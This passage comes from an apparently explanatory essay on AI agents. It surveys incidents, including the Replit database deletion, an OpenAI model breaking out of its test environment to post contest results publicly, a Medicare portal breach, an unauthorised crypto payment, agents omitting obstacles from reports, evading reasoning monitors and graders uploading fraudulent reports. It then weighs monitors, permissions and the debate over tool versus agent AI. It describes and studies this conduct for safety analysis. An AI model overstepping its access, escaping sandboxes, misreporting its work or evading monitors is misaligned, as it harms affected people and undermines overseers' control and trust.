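The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data, but an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent. The first account fits the documentation better.

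Much of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and the article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presents it as his claim. In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model that has to account for a mistake will give a plausible reason whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

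### Agents that kept trying

By 2026, some agents could work for hours or days without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model the company built for such work. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for a public post on GitHub. The test environment was supposed to block outside access, and the model tried for about an hour before it got through.

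OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. After this and similar incidents, the company suspended internal access to the model.

On June 18, 2026, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to trace what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. The company wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime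 minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on September 24 that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared normal.

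In another June case, an OpenAI model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the model's written reasoning raised the question of permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". Since the question was already in the model's reasoning, a reminder to consider permission would probably not have prevented the payment.

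OpenAI reported that in July its models gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September.

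OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6, they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem that had held back GPT-6.1.

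### Four causes

ToolEmu's requests were deliberately vague, whereas the NanoGPT case involved two clear instructions that contradicted each other. Such contradictions may be more common in practice, because an agent that reads documentation will keep finding instructions its user didn't write. The problem is related to prompt injection, since the model has to work out whose instructions to follow, although nobody planted the contest's rules as an attack.

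Conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation. Earlier OpenAI models faced the same conflict in the same contest and gave up on the public post when they could not get through. The new model persisted because OpenAI had trained it to keep working through obstacles, and an access restriction is also an obstacle to finishing the task. The Medicare agent had a legitimate research question and treated a refusal in much the same way.

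In other cases, the agent misunderstood its situation. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. It instead reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The people running the test had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. This was one of four such incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Attacking the target was the assigned task, so the case is weaker evidence of a tendency to disobey than the NanoGPT post is.

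Faulty scoring can also encourage bad behaviour in training, as it did in the boat race. In one case on OpenAI's disclosure page, a model took 24 years' worth of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another AI model, acting as grader, marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded agents for cheating that the scoring program failed to detect.

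The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that file as a source for its answer. WebGPT's developers had warned of much the same behavior.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that after a reset cleared an agent's context, the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI is not sure why the agent wrote the scripts, but suspects that training the model to resist prompt injection may have contributed.

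### Weakness as protection in 2023

The agents of 2023 were usually too weak to do much harm, even when a user asked for it, as with ChaosGPT. ToolEmu's results show the same pattern. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, failed in 45.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for the more capable GPT-3.5. Ruan and colleagues attribute Vicuna's apparent safety largely to its difficulty using the tools at all. GPT-4 failed less often than either, so greater ability did not always mean more risk. It could also help an agent foresee the effects of a careless action.

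An agent's lack of skill prevents only the kinds of harm that require skill. Deleting a database can take a single command, which an agent from 2023 could have written if its user had given it the necessary access. In the Medicare and NanoGPT cases, by contrast, the agent first had to find a way past a barrier. As models improve, a barrier that stopped last year's agent may not stop this year's, even if the barrier and the instructions are unchanged.

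### Remedies and their costs

Narrower permissions would have prevented the Replit loss. After the incident, the company separated databases and made rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. An agent that can only reach a practice copy can't delete the live data, however badly it misreads an instruction. OpenAI has likewise blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The drawback is that agents can't practise or be tested on the real web, where many will eventually work.

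Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes that permissions don't prevent. This works well for files and databases, which software can copy beforehand, but not for information that other people have already read, as OpenAI found when it closed the GitHub post. Payments and emails are also hard to take back.

Approval steps seem best suited to those irreversible actions. The usual objection is that users stop reading the requests, which is a bigger problem when more of the requests are false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor asks the user about 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, the user gets an average of 0.9 justified requests and about 100 false alarms. Clicking "continue" without looking is right more than 99% of the time, so the user soon learns to do it.

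If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, there would be about 11 false alarms for each real one. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would help less, because it would still leave about 100 false alarms for each real one. The objection is therefore strong against requests for every small step, but much weaker against a few requests about important actions. A user also needs enough information to judge each request. For example, a request to "post the results" sounds harmless if it doesn't mention that the post will be public.

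OpenAI's main technical response to unwanted actions by its long-running model was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

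That judgement is debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The replays were also imperfect, since a model doesn't necessarily take the same action twice. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but use was limited and internal, and the company was assessing its own safeguards.

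A monitor may also act too late. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, the company's monitor for its agents works asynchronously, so an agent does not wait for its verdict. The monitor could stop a long series of bad actions but might not react in time to prevent a deletion that takes one second. In the guide, OpenAI warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

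Monitors that are themselves language models can misbehave too. On October 6, 2026, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The blogger thezvi expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

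The record so far is more encouraging about monitoring than that forecast. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if developers had applied it, but they often didn't do so in time. OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of the cases on its page months after they happened.

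A pause is useful when a developer does not yet know which of these measures will work. OpenAI used its pause after the NanoGPT incident to build new tests from its model's failures. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company also agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models and systems. They may find problems OpenAI has overlooked, but their work will not replace limits on what an agent can do in the meantime.

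### Counting incidents

Public counts of incidents differ enormously:

- OpenAI's disclosure page contained 19 cases in mid-October 2026.
- California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, as Hindustan Times notes.
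- OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

These figures count different things as an "incident", from a breach of a government portal to a suspicious line in a log. 韓's *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全* reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying most of its cases were minor. A rise in the daily count could mean that agents misbehave more often, that more people use them, or that journalists and developers are looking harder.

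None of the figures comes with the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong, which is needed to calculate a meaningful rate. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, but many of them may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm. If the review had found 80 losses of control in two billion runs, for example, the rate would be one in 25 million, but that would be a poor guide to how often an agent with internet access and a difficult task loses control. The review may also have missed cases. A useful report would compare incidents with the number of runs that offered similar access, and describe how thoroughly those runs were searched.

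Developers also choose much of what the public sees. Under the framework OpenAI introduced on September 16, any employee can flag a case, but the company decides whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six working days for simple cases and twelve for those needing a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex ones. The complex cases may well be the most serious. OpenAI warns against reading its reports as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

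Earlier that month, outside researchers had reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The company then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct what had happened because the wiki kept a public edit history, a record outsiders don't have when an agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems.

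Selective disclosure can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference reflects what the two companies published more than whose agents behave better. METR also cannot rule out that companies failed to notice, or chose not to report, much more severe incidents.

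## Arguments about how general agents would come about

Researchers who built the early agents often disagreed about what would lead to a general one. Some thought an agent should start by practising in many environments, and others thought it first needed broad knowledge from text and video. Another dispute was whether a very capable AI has to act, or could be limited to giving people information. The early experiments are relevant to both disputes, though few were designed to settle them.

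### Environments first

OpenAI's case for Universe in 2016 had three steps:

1. Agents failed at new tasks because they started each one with no experience.
2. An agent that practised on a wide range of tasks would learn facts about the world and ways of solving problems that it could reuse.
3. A large enough collection of tasks would therefore produce general agents, and a high score across the collection would identify them.

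In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he wanted tasks so varied that an agent that did well on them "has to have learned something general".

Training an agent on many tasks doesn't necessarily give it general skills if it can learn each task separately. DeepMind's Gato learned hundreds of tasks, but its practice on other Atari games did not help it learn Boxing. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on 100 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew and had almost closed at 16,000, probably because a general skill is easier to learn than separate solutions to so many levels.

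Brockman's inference therefore seems sound only for a very large number of tasks, and Universe probably had far too few. In CoinRun, agents needed thousands of levels of one simple game. Universe had about a thousand environments, and OpenAI described only "hundreds" of them as ready for reinforcement learning.

The second step has better support. Training on many games helped the first SIMA agent in each of them, and variety also helped in Apple's experiments with synthetic tools.

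### Knowledge first

Andrej Karpathy worked on a Universe agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" and said his own project came far too early. An agent that types and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a lot of computing power and learns nothing. He thinks an agent first needs a neural network that represents the world well, which training on internet text provides, and should practice in environments afterwards.

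OpenAI's VPT is the closest thing to a controlled test of this claim. In Minecraft, reinforcement learning made almost no progress when it started from a random model, but it produced an agent that could craft a diamond pickaxe when it started from a model trained to imitate human video. The SIMA 2 results also suggest that knowledge alone is not enough, since Gemini models that weren't trained on actions succeeded in at most 7% of tasks in the training games.

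Some agents learned long tasks without human examples, including OpenAI Five, QWeb, which learned to fill in web forms, and the runner-up in the Pokémon competition, which used only reinforcement learning. But in all three cases people had made success less rare by adding small rewards along the way or starting the agent on easier tasks. Prior knowledge matters most when people can do neither.

These results show that the knowledge-first route worked sooner. They don't prove that the environments-first route was impossible, because nobody has trained a Universe-style agent from scratch with the computing power that now goes into a leading language model.

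Karpathy also told Patel that training on text gives a model both facts and general problem-solving methods, and that models rely too much on the facts. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Gemini's long search for tea in Pokémon Blue fits this view, since the model remembered a fact from a different version of the game.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. The scores of under 1% in March 2026 seemed to confirm that language models do badly on tasks unlike the text they were trained on, but by September GPT-6 Astra had passed 60% even with a minimal harness. Either side can cite this improvement as evidence, because it could have come from better general knowledge or from practice on similar games.

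### Silver and Sutton's return to experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent. They add that imitating people can't produce discoveries nobody has made. They say an agent's own experience doesn't run out in this way, because a stronger agent generates more useful data.

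"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses as its main example AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using software that checks whether a proof is valid. This supports the claim that agents can learn from experience, but it doesn't show that they can do so without human examples to start from.

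Silver and Sutton agree with Karpathy that agents trained on games never got from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. But they add that with the switch to human data, agents lost the ability to discover things for themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done in chess and Go. Karpathy also wants reinforcement learning after training on text, so he and they disagree mostly about which stage will matter more from now on.

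Choosing the reward is a major obstacle for Silver and Sutton. They object to rewards based on what a human judge expects to work, because an agent trained on them can't find strategies that the judge undervalues. They prefer rewards based on the actual consequences of the agent's actions. A cooking assistant would learn from whether someone enjoyed the cake, not from an expert's opinion of the recipe. A fitness assistant could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward.

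An agent can exploit any such number, as one did with the score in the boat race. Silver and Sutton therefore propose two levels of learning. The agent pursues measured signals such as heart rate, while feedback from the user keeps adjusting how the system selects and combines them. This feedback could have corrected the boat's behavior, since anyone watching would have seen it going in circles. It would work less well for cheating that the user doesn't notice, which might include some of the exploits by reasoning models. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods.

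An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions will also make mistakes that affect people. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this problem with MIT Technology Review when Universe came out. An agent could not reasonably learn to teach by trial and error, she said, because "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions." The same problem applies to Silver and Sutton's example of a language tutor rewarded by exam results. Exam results also arrive months after a lesson, whereas a computer could check each of AlphaProof's proofs. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in such delays because they may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

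So far, the evidence favours them where software can check the result quickly, as in mathematics, programming and simulated tool use. There is much less evidence for their larger idea of an agent that goes on learning for years. SIMA 2 improved by practising in ASKA, but only over a few rounds of training. OpenClaw carries notes from one day to the next, but this doesn't retrain its model on what happened.

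### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong foundation for general agents. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that a machine learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, largely from sensory data such as video. The machine would predict the important features of a scene instead of every pixel, and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

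He has also argued in talks that models which write one token at a time will drift into error, because the risk of a mistake compounds over tokens as it does over an agent's steps. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only about 0.005% of 10,000-token ones. Agents now often finish long jobs that require writing far more than 10,000 tokens, most likely because they can fix many of their mistakes.

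LeCun's argument for world models is harder to test. VPT learned from video, but it imitated players rather than planning with predictions. The Gemini model inside SIMA 2 can process images as well as text, so SIMA 2's success can't be credited to text alone. None of the main game and browser agents used his design, so their results can't show whether it would have done better.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

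All of these researchers wanted to build agents, but Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether anyone needed to. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) assessed a research group that worried about the goals of a future superintelligent agent. He thought the group had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool.

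A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He argued that it has no reason to trick its user, because it only displays the result.

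The proposal depends on three claims:

- Developers can separate the calculation from the action.
- A system that only informs would still be extremely useful.
- People would choose to keep it that way.

The first claim has held up well for language models. A model's tool call is only text until a separate program, the harness, executes it. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Auto-GPT, a free program built around GPT-4, did this.

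The second claim also has support, since a great many people use chatbots only for answers. However, a strict version of the proposal would limit those answers. GPT-3 answered trivia questions more accurately when given WebGPT's findings, which WebGPT had to search and follow links to get. Karnofsky allowed for this by suggesting that a tool could have a small set of safe actions for collecting data, and more freedom once people had tested it in a particular field.

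He was less interested in defending the third claim. He wrote that if developers raced to build agents for power, they would probably also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the right response would be security measures to stop them.

### Branwen's reply

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and since revised, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons why AI tools would become agents.

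One reason is economic. A person who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. If the person takes a share h of the total time and the AI becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose an AI needs nine minutes for a job and a person needs one minute to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes instead of ten, and checking takes up more than half of that time. Even an instant AI could only make the process ten times faster. Branwen adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In chess contests between teams that combined people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, he writes, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a wrong click.

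This argument is strong for stock trading, where milliseconds matter, but weaker for someone buying a sofa, who can spare a minute to check the order.

His other reason is that a system that can act becomes more intelligent, because it can choose what to look at, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful, which real agents often haven't. It also covers only performance, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's point about safety.

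Branwen defines actions very broadly, including even a network attending more to one part of an image than another. A system could do that and still have no effect on the world beyond its answer. Searches like WebGPT's are better evidence for his claim, though they are also the kind of limited action Karnofsky was willing to allow.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a different route. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan may well involve using the tool itself, since it is one of the most capable resources available. A person would still have to carry out the plan, but this is little protection if they trust the tool and don't understand what the plan would cause.

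*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training on harder problems makes models behave more like agents, whether or not developers want this. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 could already run commands in that test, so the example shows an agent exceeding its limits rather than a pure tool becoming an agent.

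### Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could do almost anything without any single agent pursuing broad goals of its own.

Plugins and the Model Context Protocol somewhat resemble Drexler's division of labour, with separate services for travel, shopping or calculation. But a single general model usually connects these services and selects which one to call next, so the planning is much less divided than the tools. Drexler did not predict that there would be no agents. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

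Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more detailed design for an AI tool, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Its training would not depend on its effects on the real world, so it should have no incentive to influence events. A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when a poll affects an election, so the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

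Bengio and colleagues want to use the system for scientific research and for building safer AI. They also accept that companies may build agents anyway, and suggest it as a guardrail. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if

P(harm | action, situation) > the accepted risk

If the limit were 1% and the system estimated a 5% chance that a command to delete old files would destroy something important, the command would not run.

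This gives Scientist AI a use even if Branwen is right about competition, because an automatic check is much faster than a human one. Such a guardrail is needed, since one of OpenAI's own automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports. But Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan, not a finished system. They expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because its training would get closer to a single best solution. Nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a leading language model. A guardrail that gave too many false alarms would also face the same commercial pressure as a human reviewer.

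### From reading pages to placing orders

OpenAI's products offer a test of whether AI tools remain tools or become agents. In March 2023, ChatGPT's browser could fetch a shop's page but could not submit an order form. In January 2025, Operator could fill in the form and place the order once the user had confirmed it. OpenAI had started with strict limits and removed one of the most important in less than two years, as we would expect from Branwen's argument.

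However, the case also fits Karnofsky's suggestion that people should extend a system's freedom step by step. With Operator, the user still made the final decision. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI removed the limit because its tests had gone well or because its competitors were doing the same, and the two explanations have very different implications for safety.

Shopping is also an easy case for agents. People want the purchase more than advice about it, and can often return a wrong item. A hospital or a court might keep an AI in an advisory role for much longer. Hardly any of OpenAI's users with personal accounts were using the Codex agent by June 2026. No one has tested what would happen if a law required AI to remain a tool. Branwen himself expected that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields.

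### Forecasts from 2016, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI expected in 2016 that future agents would look things up online, manage email and calendars, and do small paid jobs on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Assistants now look things up and manage email and calendars. OpenAI predicted these uses correctly but expected them to come from Universe, and they came from language models instead. Brunskill doubted that Universe would lead to a fully general AI, and it did not.

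In *Import AI*, Clark predicted that access to rich environments would matter more than fixed datasets. For several years the opposite happened, as developers trained language models on ever larger collections of text. But his prediction was probably just early. It looked much better by 2026, because developers were then generating simulated tools and tasks by the tens of thousands.

In 2023, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting AI to outside services. The prediction came true with the Model Context Protocol, which a competitor developed. The excitement about Auto-GPT in spring 2023 was premature, since reviewers could hardly find a task it did well. Coding agents and OpenClaw later used the same basic loop with much better models.

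The 2025 forecasts depend on what counts as an agent. Many people in the industry called 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy replied that it would be the decade of agents. He was thinking of an agent as something like an employee or intern, and told Patel in an interview that current systems "just don't work" by that standard. He said they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He admitted that his ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching other predictions. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he read the interview, and noted that Karpathy was using a different definition. Auto-GPT had already been an agent in 2023 by the loosest definitions.

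Most of the ten years in Karpathy's forecast are still to come. His doubts about agents' ability have become outdated fastest, because the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from about two hours in August 2025 to at least 16 hours in May 2026. Agents' lack of lasting learning has changed less, as they still depend heavily on notes and summaries. Employers also expect interns to stay within their assigned job, and OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks.
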